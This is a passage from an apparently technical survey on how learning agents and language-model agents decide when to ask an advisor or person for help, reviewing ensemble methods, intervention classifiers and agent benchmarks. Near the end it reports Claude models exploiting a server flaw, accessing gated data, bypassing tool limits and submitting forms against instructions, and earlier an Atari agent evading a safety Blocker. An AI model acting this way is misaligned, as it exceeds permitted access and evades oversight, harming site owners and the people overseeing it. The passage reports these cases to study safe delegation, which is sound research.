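where *y* ranges over the actions available in *s′*, and the first Qₖ comes from a slightly older copy of the same head. Because each head learns from its own estimates of later states, doubt spreads backwards from places the agent has never been. If one head values an unexplored room at 10 and another values it at 0, then with γ = 0.9 they value stepping through the door at 9 and 0. An agent that asks when its heads disagree would therefore ask at the door.

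Some methods that need less computation lose this warning. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove that a common kind of variational training can leave an agent entirely sure about the door even when it is unsure about the room. They also examine dropout, which produces varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. Duplicating every observation does not change the spread of those predictions, so an agent that relied on that spread might never have enough data to stop asking.

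The 2016 agent acted without an advisor, following one randomly chosen head throughout each episode to approximate posterior sampling. With ten heads, it reached human-level scores on Atari games about 30% faster on average than the standard method.

Those Atari runs trained every head on all the data, without resampling, because resampling made little difference to the scores and required more computation. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) reports that giving each head a random 75% of the data lowered performance in the environments tested. In practice, the heads differ largely because they start from different random weights. Osband and Blundell's team warned that this "will not work in all situations", and that the shared body makes the heads less diverse.

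### Random priors

If an agent has never received a reward, all its heads can learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states it has never visited. Small linear ensembles fail in the same way. The 2018 paper's remedy is to give each ensemble member a second network with random weights that never change:

prediction of member *k* = trained network *k* + fixed random network *k*

Training makes the first network cancel out the second where there are data. It doesn't force this elsewhere, so the ensemble members' predictions usually still differ there. Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this method draws exactly from the posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise, but the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

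One test is a grid of N rows in which only one sequence of N moves earns the reward, and each correct move before the end carries a small penalty. An agent that explores by acting randomly needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes, or about 10¹⁸ for N = 60. With an ensemble of twenty networks with random priors, the number of episodes needed grew roughly as N³, while the same ensemble without priors failed on large grids. On a task where the agent has to swing up a pole and balance it, only the ensemble with priors ever earned a positive total reward.

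These results show that random priors can preserve an ensemble's uncertainty about unexplored states. But the agents used that uncertainty to seek those states out, which is the behaviour an advisor is supposed to prevent near a trap.

### Asking when the heads disagree

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the spread between heads to decide when to ask. For A actions, they define the agent's doubt in state *s* as

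(1/A) · Σₓ Var[ Q₁(s, x), …, Q_K(s, x) ]

The agent asks if its doubt exceeds a fixed threshold and the advisor is available. Otherwise it acts as usual, exploratory actions included.

The first experiment tested a five-headed agent in a small gridworld with holes. When the agent was next to a hole, it had a 25% chance of falling in, whatever it did. A fall gave a reward of −1 and ended the episode, and reaching the goal gave +1. The advisor followed the optimal policy and could supply up to 700 steps of advice over 1,000 episodes. Once the agent asked, the advisor stayed in control until the episode ended.

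The agent that asked when uncertain stopped asking early in training, with part of its advice budget unused. Two other agents used the whole budget. One received advice at random times, and the other received it whenever the advisor judged that the best and worst actions differed greatly in value. The agent that asked when uncertain got more reward than the first and about as much as the second. An agent without advice had still not caught up after 1,000 episodes. In the video game Pong, with a previously trained agent as advisor, asking when uncertain beat all three alternatives and again used less advice than the other two advised agents.

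So the number of queries fell without a preset schedule. Da Silva and colleagues reported rewards but not how many times the agent fell into a hole while learning.

Averaging over heads and actions can also hide one head's prediction of danger. Suppose four of five heads value an action at 0.9, while the fifth predicts a fall and values it at −1. If the heads agree on the other three actions, the doubt is about 0.14, which is above the gridworld threshold of 0.11, so the agent asks. If only one of ten heads predicts the fall, the doubt is 0.08 and the agent acts alone. Kosoy's agent would delegate in both cases.

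A deeper problem in the original two-button machine is that the heads learn only from rewards, so they can't infer that *b* is dangerous when the advisor avoids it. If the agent asks and the advisor presses *a*, the heads learn that *a* gives a reward but get no data about *b*. If their estimates for *b* continue to differ, which random priors make more likely, the agent's uncertainty may never fall below the threshold, and it keeps asking until the budget runs out. If the estimates happen to converge, the agent stops asking without knowing that *b* breaks the machine, and ordinary exploration will eventually make it press *b*.

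Sahir and Das (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also gave the agent a model of its advisor. In one version, the agent asks only if both it and this model are uncertain, and otherwise can reuse what the model has learned. They report that this may improve learning on several Atari games. The rule reduces the number of queries, but if the model of the advisor is confident and wrong, the agent would not ask even when it is uncertain itself.

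### Learning what the advisor would do

An ensemble trained to predict the advisor's actions handles the two-button machine better. After enough answers, every member predicts *a*, so the agent stops asking and has no reason to press *b*. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) builds an agent of this kind by extending DAgger, a method in which a learner repeatedly acts, collects the advisor's preferred actions for the states it reached, and retrains on everything collected so far.

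In EnsembleDAgger, the agent acts alone if it passes two tests. The doubt rule requires the variance of the ensemble's proposed actions to be below a limit. The discrepancy rule requires the average proposal to be close to what the advisor would do, so checking it requires the advisor's answer. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a later method that uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, describes the advisor as supplying an action at every time step. EnsembleDAgger therefore limits when the agent may act but doesn't by itself reduce the advisor's work.

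Their first experiment used a pendulum whose motor is too weak to rescue it from some positions. They counted a failure whenever the pendulum left the region from which the advisor could still bring it to its target. States outside that region are traps for this advisor, although each new trial started afresh. Ten networks with the doubt rule alone produced no failures in 30 repetitions of six training rounds. The discrepancy rule alone led to failures at both settings they tried, because a poorly trained network sometimes agrees with the advisor by chance in a dangerous state. Under both rules, the region in which the learner could act alone grew from round to round.

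This is the most encouraging safety result among these experiments, but it covers only 180 trials. If the true failure rate were 1% per trial, there would still be about a 16% chance of seeing no failures in 180 trials. At that rate, an agent that had to survive 1,000 such trials without a reset would almost certainly fail.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Menda and colleagues had no strict definition of failure, so they compared scores. For the same loss of score during training, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule.

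Menda and colleagues' method assumes that unfamiliar states are dangerous and familiar ones are safe. This is reasonable if the advisor keeps well away from danger. But if the task requires the advisor to walk along a cliff edge every day, the edge becomes familiar, the networks' outputs agree, and the agent acts alone where a small error is fatal. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave both it and how to choose the two limits to future work.

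### Adding an estimate of risk

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, addressed the cliff-edge problem by having the robot also ask in familiar states where it is likely to fail. Novelty is measured by the disagreement among five networks trained on resampled data. A separate network estimates the discounted chance that the robot will complete the task if it continues alone, and the risk is 1 minus this estimate. The robot calls a person if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The person then keeps control until the robot's proposed actions match the person's and the risk has fallen.

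The person sets a budget for how often the robot may call, and the thresholds are computed from it. Hoque and colleagues chose 1% of steps, so each threshold is the 99th percentile of the values in states the robot has already visited. This saves tuning, but it fixes the approximate rate of calls in advance. In steady operation, such a threshold produces about 10,000 calls in a million steps, however well the robot has learned. A robot that was in danger on 5% of its steps would call on at most about a fifth of those steps.

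In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. All the methods below started with 30 human demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps. An episode failed if the robot had not finished after 175 steps.

| What triggers human control | Successful episodes during training | Steps under human control | Successes alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who watches constantly | 83 of 83 | 1,705 | 57 of 100 |
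| Disagreement only | 72 of 81 | 936 | 49 of 100 |
| Risk only | 62 of 80 | 2,555 | 49 of 100 |
| Disagreement or risk | 76 of 86 | 4,153 | 73 of 100 |

Adding the risk estimate to the disagreement trigger greatly improved the robot's performance after training, but it didn't make training safer. About 12% of training episodes failed with both triggers and 11% with disagreement alone. No episode failed under the human who watched constantly, and that human controlled the robot for less than half as many steps as the human did under the combined rule. The extra human data may explain part of the improvement, although a robot trained on 45 demonstrations with no later help succeeded only 24 times out of 100.

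The robot also ran ten test episodes by itself every 2,000 steps to learn the risk estimate. Near a trap, it would need recorded failures or a simulator instead of these episodes.

Hoque and colleagues also tested whether calling a person helped after training. With a person on call, the robot succeeded in all 20 peg trials. A surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs succeeded in all 15 trials with help and in 12 of 15 without. Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots. They completed an average of 9.2 tasks when the combined rule called them, compared with 5.1 when they had to watch all three constantly. A reasonable automatic trigger can therefore work better than constant watching when one person supervises several robots, even though it missed failures that an observer of one robot caught.

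### Driving and robot experiments from 2026

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to cross intersections that had no traffic lights. The advisor was a rule-based driving program that knew the position of every vehicle. The car asked for advice when its heads disagreed or when the predicted bad outcomes of its chosen action varied widely. The threshold for each measure was a percentile of its recent values.

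In the best version, the advisor took over for five steps at a time, then paused for five, and was available for half of the training. The success rate at intersections the car had never encountered rose from 67% to 74% in dense traffic and from 55% to 61% in the densest traffic. These gains are modest given that results varied by about five percentage points between runs and each method had only three training runs. Advice that lasted a single step brought no improvement.

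Making the advisor available for 75% of training lowered success to 64% and 47%, below that of a car trained without advice. The car did worse because it had practised too little alone and, unlike Kosoy's agent, had to drive without its advisor in the final test. Abouelazm and colleagues measured only that final performance and did not report crashes during training.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, compared their own method for robot arms with EnsembleDAgger and found that EnsembleDAgger asked for help too often. In their three tasks, people had to control the arm for 16%, 26% and 27% of the steps when ensemble disagreement triggered the request. People who watched and decided for themselves when to step in intervened on 10%, 6% and 20% of the steps. Yuan and colleagues' method needed human input on about 6%, 5% and 6%, counting a spoken or written question as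 one step.

The excess arises because a task can often be done in several ways. In their simulated task, half of the demonstrations placed a nut with its handle to the left and half to the right. Networks trained on such data can disagree strongly when either choice would succeed. Menda and colleagues had assumed an advisor with one main way of acting.

### Fewer queries or fewer failures

Each experiment addresses only part of Kosoy's guarantee, which covers both regret and delegations in a single unending run.

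| Experiment | After a failure | Queries over time | Failures while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with holes | New episode | Stopped before the budget ran out | No count |
| Pendulum | New trial | Advisor answered at every step but took control in fewer states | 0 in 180 trials |
| Ring and peg | New episode | Thresholds aimed at a fixed rate | 10 in 86 episodes |
| Intersections | New episode | No figures | No count |
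| Robot arm | New trial | Compared between methods, not over time | No separate count |

None of these experiments shows both a falling number of queries and almost no failures, and none bounds the number of queries or failures over a longer run.

*Leave no Trace* (2017) comes closer to measuring permanent mistakes. Its agent learns to return to its starting state so that a person has to reset it less often. The paper tests whether aborting an attempt early avoids these resets, using simulated robots, two of them near a cliff. It reports that ensembles are safer. However, the agent has no advisor, and a person still rescues it after a fall.

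### Networks that agree and are wrong

Too much disagreement among ensemble members wastes the advisor's time, but too little is more dangerous. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that make predictions about linked data, such as traffic on connected roads. Independently trained members computed nearly the same function, and they continued to agree even as their errors grew on inputs unlike the training data. An agent that relied on such an ensemble to decide when to ask would act alone when it needed help.

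Making the members more powerful may make this worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) compares ten groups of networks, with 1 to 64 networks in each group. As the groups grew, they disagreed less, and their disagreement became less useful for telling pictures of house numbers from the pictures of animals and vehicles that the networks had trained on. Very wide single networks showed a similar pattern. Averaging many networks removes the individual quirks that caused much of the disagreement.

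Adding more members of the same size to an ensemble generally helps, up to a point. In the gridworld, the agent's estimated uncertainty jumped suddenly in new situations when it had two heads, but changed smoothly when it had 100. In the experiments with random priors, larger ensembles solved larger grids, but the benefit soon levelled off. Neither result shows how well an ensemble detects rare dangers, for which even 100 independent draws from the exact posterior can be too few. Adding members also can't correct an error that all of them share.

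Random priors address the shared error more directly, but the evidence for them comes from exploration tasks, not from agents deciding when to ask near a trap.

Even a good measure of uncertainty needs a threshold for when to ask. Da Silva and colleagues set one by hand for each game and tested the agent in that same game, so their results don't show how the threshold would perform elsewhere. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) finds that, in simulated driving, an ensemble-style measure with a fixed threshold doesn't match when people choose to intervene and doesn't adjust as the agent improves. The paper's method instead learns when to ask from human interventions.

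### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Researchers use "calibrated" for thresholds with different guarantees. *RESETTLE* (2026), a method for robots, compares two random proposals from the same network and hands control to a recovery program if they differ too much twice in a row. The threshold is a percentile of the disagreement on five training runs. This choice controls how often an alarm sounds in ordinary conditions, but not how many real failures the method misses. The paper describes disagreement as a proxy and "not a direct test of physical feasibility or task failure". Waiting for a second alarm filters out noise but allows one more unsupervised decision.

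Yuan and colleagues use conformal prediction, which does limit misses. Their robot samples ten plans and predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator. A model that handles both images and text then rates how well each outcome fits the instruction, with "none of these" as a further option. The calibration works as follows:

1. Collect a set of example tasks and have a person mark every correct option at each stage.
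2. For each task, record the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option.
3. Set a cut-off that about 85% of these recorded values exceed.
4. In use, keep every option above the cut-off. If a single plan remains, carry it out. If several options remain, ask the user which they meant. If only "none of these" remains, ask a person to take over.

A proof shows that the robot then keeps all the correct options with probability at least 85%, or more generally 1 − ε for any chosen error rate ε. The proof assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples and that the descriptions of predicted outcomes are accurate, but it makes no assumption about how good the model is.

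The guarantee limits misses but not queries, so a useless model could meet it by keeping every option and asking every time. Yuan and colleagues found that their model's raw probabilities led to excessive asking, and they had to improve the probabilities to get the low query rates.

The guarantee is also an average over tasks. If 5% of tasks are dangerous, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still satisfy an 85% guarantee. It also applies to each task separately, whereas an agent near traps needs a limit on the total risk. Setting ε to 0.1% would keep the chance of any miss over 50 tasks below 5%, but the method would then need at least 999 example tasks to set a useful cut-off, and Yuan and colleagues had 80. They also recalibrate whenever the robot learns from new corrections, because its plans then change.

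If the advisor changes, an old calibration no longer applies. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a robot that recalibrates as people correct it. In one experiment, the robot had learned to wipe a whiteboard in straight lines before the person switched to a zigzag. EnsembleDAgger did not detect the need for more help. The robot that recalibrated asked for help, but only about halfway through the episode, after enough corrections had widened its estimate of its own error. This delay is acceptable for wiping a whiteboard, but it would be too long to prevent an irreversible mistake in the first half of an episode.

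## Learned query policies in experiments and in deployed language-model agents

An ensemble measures the agent's uncertainty, but the designer still has to choose how much uncertainty justifies a question. The designer can instead train a learned query policy, a classifier or policy that uses the current situation, and often the agent's proposed action, to determine whether the agent acts or hands over to the advisor. It keeps no explicit posterior. It can be trained on a record of when a person stepped in, or with a reward that shrinks with every question. In language-model agents, the tendency to ask questions arises less directly, from the model's general training and from the agent's instructions.

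These policies don't use a list of hypotheses, so they need little computation even in a complicated world. But they have to recognise dangers that were rare in their training data or missing from it. If a danger comes up once in 20,000 situations on average, a set of 20,000 labelled situations has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, just as a small ensemble can miss an unlikely hypothesis. Kosoy's safety check also misses dangers that none of its listed hypotheses describe, but it needs no examples of the dangers they do describe.

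### A classifier that imitates a person's interventions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained such a classifier for three Atari games. They defined one catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A person watched a new agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

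The Blocker serves the same purpose as Kosoy's safety check, except that it replaces a forbidden action without querying an advisor. The number of human decisions is therefore fixed in advance, at about 20,000, and the experiment tests only whether the agent stays safe afterwards. To make misses rare, Saunders and colleagues started with a threshold so low that the Blocker also stopped many harmless actions, then raised it until the agent could learn the game.

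In Pong and Space Invaders, the guarded agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked unchanged on agents with other designs and learning methods, including an agent previously rewarded in training for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder, partly because an agent can score more points by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and for a long time deaths were rare. But after 16 million frames the agent found a new way. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. This position looks unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to stop it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

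Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. An agent with no guard had a death rate of 0.005, fifty times as high.

The first Blocker's failure shows why a low error rate on recorded data is weak evidence of safety. A learning agent repeats whatever earns reward, so if the classifier misses a rewarding way to cause a catastrophe, the agent will use it more and more. The classifier's error rate can therefore rise during training even though the classifier hasn't changed.

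The designer also can't remove the guard once the agent has learned. Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents with the same kind of penalty but no blocking, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong the cause was forgetting. While an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it gets no fresh experience of the penalty, and later training can overwrite what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The guarded agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the agent's learning and made it always take its most probable action.

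They also estimated how much human time the method needs:

human time = time per label × situations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, one situation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, so labelling took about 4.4 hours. An agent that has learned to avoid the zone attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 situations. Collecting 120 examples from it would take about 110 days, so training a Blocker takes much longer when the agent is already fairly safe. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, Saunders and colleagues considered treating every fatal fall from a ledge as a catastrophe. The agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and a person would need at least a year to watch them. They conclude that their version of the method would not scale to such games. Agents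 that learn from less experience would now shorten the wait, but a person would still have to see enough examples of each kind of catastrophe.

A person could also avert all three catastrophes at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues point out that losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier. Avoiding a trap that begins so early would require a person who understands the game well enough to recognize the error, and a classifier that can learn to recognize it from yes-or-no labels.

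They suggest letting the person rest while the agent is in familiar territory and calling them back when it approaches something new. They add that the rule for calling the person must have no false negatives, so the need for near-perfect reliability only shifts from the Blocker to the query rule. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method for real robots, also gives this kind of decision to a learned policy. An intervention agent learns alongside the robot and decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to give control back. People can still take over as a backstop.

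### Asking for help when the coin has moved

A query rule can trigger a request for help in an unfamiliar situation only if it detects the situation in time. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it was in a random place, and an agent without help tended to jump over it and keep running to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The advisor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places.

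Trinh and colleagues compared seven query rules on 1,000 test levels. Under five of them, the agent asked for help when it only weakly preferred its chosen or favourite action. The other two used an anomaly detector, a network that learns what familiar inputs look like and gives a high score to anything different. One detector took the screen image as input, and the other took the agent's internal representation of it. Each rule's threshold was a percentile of the values the agent produced during training.

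All seven rules did better than never asking. But among rules that asked on the same share of steps, asking at random did significantly better than the five preference rules and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Under the preference rules, the agent usually asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin, and rarely when it came to the coin in the middle of the level. Random questions were spread over the whole level, so the advisor could often guide the agent before it had gone wrong.

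An agent that asks for help too late in CoinRun loses one level, but near a trap the same delay would make the question useless. Asking at random would not be an acceptable substitute there, because the agent could do permanent damage between questions, as it could with forced delegation.

Trinh and colleagues trained two query policies directly on the test levels, with the advisor present, to find out how much better a query rule could be. A designer could not normally do this, since it requires access to the situations the agent will meet in use. Both policies did far better than all the other rules, and also better than the advisor playing alone. The policy that received the screen image queried the advisor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation and queried on 6.1% of steps with the coin present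 and 13.4% without. This second policy had learned to query near ledges, because the coin was often on one.

Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. During training the agent could collect the full reward by running to the right, so it never needed to detect the coin. If they are right, no threshold on the agent's confidence can make it ask for help when the coin is in the wrong place. The distance-based rule that Plaut and colleagues proved safe would also fail if it measured distance in this representation, because two levels that differed only in the coin would have the same representation.

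### Twenty-three methods and no winner

Results from CoinRun, a single game, might not be typical. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control") and used it to compare 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. In each environment, the agent mastered a set of training tasks without an advisor. It then faced unfamiliar tasks and decided at each step whether it or the advisor should act, so it could take back control after giving it up.

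On a step where the advisor acts, the score is

reward − α · R

where R is the advisor's average reward per step and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0, asking is free. If α is 1, an agent that always asks ends up with roughly nothing. Danesh and colleagues combined the results for several values of α into one number, since users will differ in how much they mind being asked.

In most of the methods, the agent asks the advisor for help when some measure of confidence or familiarity crosses a threshold, which the designer has to set without seeing the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues chose the threshold by simulating the test on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained copy as the agent and the fully trained agent as the advisor. They then used the threshold that did best in the simulation for the real test.

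No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of the agent's confidence did significantly better than an anomaly detector in ten environments.

Danesh and colleagues trained query policies by reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with the advisor available, as an upper reference point. In the video games and robot tasks, the practical methods often fell far short of these policies. To find out why, they gave each environment's best method a perfect way of choosing between thresholds. This helped little in most environments, so the rehearsal was not the main problem. Replacing the threshold rule with the policies trained on the test tasks improved results substantially in ten environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold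 on a single number is too simple a rule. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the replacement policies were more flexible and had also trained on the test tasks, and either difference could explain the improvement.

The rehearsal has a limitation that matters near traps. It works only if the undertrained copy fails about as badly as the real agent will later, so the designer needs to know roughly how badly that will be. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not arrange this. Even when the overall level of failure matches, the copy fails at things the real agent will have learned by then, and a danger that is new to both never comes up in the rehearsal.

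Every task restarts, so the score also gives no special weight to permanent mistakes. The open problems Danesh and colleagues name include continuing tasks, human advisors, and questions whose cost varies with the situation.

### Whether language-model agents ask

In these games, the researchers added a query policy to a finished agent. A language-model agent uses a language model to carry out tasks through commands and software tools. It can ask a question in plain words at any point. Whether it asks depends on the model, its instructions and the harness, the software that gives the model its context and runs its commands.

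Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AM-Bench* for five models in four harnesses. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory, and wrote one complete and six incomplete versions of each. In the incomplete versions, the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Every model attempted every version three times in every harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate the value of an answer, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task.

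| What the task description lacked | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

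The last column roughly indicates how often the agents asked. With constraints missing, no run did both, so the whole gain of 3.2 percentage points comes from runs that contained a question. The same systems succeeded about 76% of the time with complete information, so if the tasks on which they asked were of average difficulty, they asked in only about 4% of these runs. The same calculation for a missing goal gives at least 30%. The agents therefore asked fairly often when they couldn't tell what to do, and seldom when they could finish the task but might not have been allowed to do it that way. An agent near a trap needs an advisor mostly in the second kind of case.

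When a constraint was missing, the agents often had no sign that any restriction existed. The ambiguous version is a better test because its wording still hinted at one. Agents broke a constraint in more than half of the ambiguous runs, and answers to their questions would have raised the rate of full success by only about three percentage points.

Asking rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. Averaged over the incomplete tasks, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. A developer who changes the harness therefore has to measure again how often the model asks.

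An agent with a good average success rate can also be unreliable. In the Codex harness, agents succeeded on 22% of runs with incomplete information. They succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36% of the tasks, but all three times on fewer than 10%. The last figure is the most relevant for an agent that can't undo its mistakes, and even three attempts are very few compared with a long deployment. Even a good average over separate runs doesn't limit how many questions an agent will ask over its lifetime or the chance that it ever makes a permanent mistake.

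Huang and colleagues mention two other benchmarks that are closer to the problem of traps. UnderSpecBench gives agents unclear instructions for managing software systems and checks whether they act on the wrong target or exceed their permitted scope. AppWorld-UL includes tests of whether agents seek approval.

When an agent asks a question matters as much as what it asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models through 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively. That is late if an earlier action was irreversible, as it was for the CoinRun agent that asked at the wall. Newer models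 have replaced all three. The right rate of asking is also not 100%, because the tasks came from a collection in which some gaps are benign, meaning that an agent can succeed without the missing information.

An agent can also recognise that information is missing and act without asking for it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with the meaningless text "xxxx" and let models either act or ask what the task was. In some responses, the model stated that the task was missing and then acted anyway. Better uncertainty estimates would not have helped in those cases, because the model had already identified the problem and failed only to ask about it.

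Current models are fairly competent at asking questions when their instructions tell them to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real software commissions on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent first questioned a simulated client and then had to build the software without further contact. The strongest of nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every acceptance test on 67 of the 100 tasks. The weakest model's software did so on 39. Models that understood the requirements better also tended to deliver more working software.

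*SWE-Clar* measures how well an agent asks questions when told to, so it can't show whether the agent would have stopped to ask on its own. Requiring the agent to ask everything in advance is also a limitation. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, on average about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came out only after the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that asks only at the start has to anticipate such requirements, and some dangers become visible only once the work is under way.

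*Asking What Matters* (2026) studies reward-driven training for software agents that question a simulated user before starting work. To find out which questions are worth asking, the researchers analysed 700 tasks with missing information and calculated a Shapley value for each kind of information, which is the average change in success from adding it to different combinations of the other kinds. An agent trained to ask for high-value information should waste fewer questions on details that don't matter.

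But rewarding average success has the same weakness here as in meta-training. The agent learns to risk a rare disaster if asking the advisor loses more reward on average than the risk does. To prevent this, the designer would have to give disasters extra weight.

### What deployed agents do

Benchmarks use artificial gaps, so it helps to know what agents do in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. In 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, summarises the same study and gives the rates on the most complex tasks as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions. (A turn lasts from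 when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic also classified why the agent stopped. In 35% of the sampled cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. In 11% it asked for approval before taking an action, which is the closest match to asking an advisor near a trap.

The agent asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that its asking follows its uncertainty to some extent. But the data include only the questions it asked, not those it should have asked, so asking in 16% of turns could be more than enough or half of what is needed. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. In 32% of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in some of these cases the agent should presumably have asked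 first. Users can interrupt only when they notice a problem, though, so the most dangerous omissions may not appear among the interruptions.

Many users also have protection that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, because Claude Code by default needs the user's approval for every action. New users switch to automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. As users approve fewer actions individually, more depends on whether the agent asks or the user notices a problem in time.

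Anthropic separately examined about a million tool uses by agents built on its models, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most such actions are not traps in Kosoy's sense, but at this rate an agent that takes 10,000 actions would take about 80 irreversible ones.

Developers could estimate the missing count by having people review a random sample of the actions that an agent took without asking. If reviewers found none that called for a question among 3,000 such actions, developers could be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of all the actions the agent took without asking called for one. At a minute per action, the review would take 50 hours. A rate of 0.1% would still allow ten missed questions in 10,000 actions, so developers would do better to sample irreversible actions much more heavily than the rest. Like the labels that Saunders and colleagues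 collected, the estimate would apply only while the agent and its tasks stayed much the same.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some of what such a review might find. In the reported cases, Claude models acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies, in ways nobody had intended. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

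According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server, and used it to run the calculations there. A delegating agent could naturally hand over to its advisor at an obstacle like this error, but these models apparently treated obstacles as part of the task.

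Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms. This gap resembles the missing constraints in *AM-Bench*, where agents hardly ever asked. The police marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days after it was made.

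In another evaluation, the same model had an explicit instruction to stop before submitting a form. It still submitted the form several times because it wrongly expected a confirmation page first. A clearer instruction or a stronger inclination to ask before submitting might not have prevented this, since the model didn't expect the button to submit the form. A query policy that depends on the agent's own prediction of an action's effect fails whenever that prediction is wrong.

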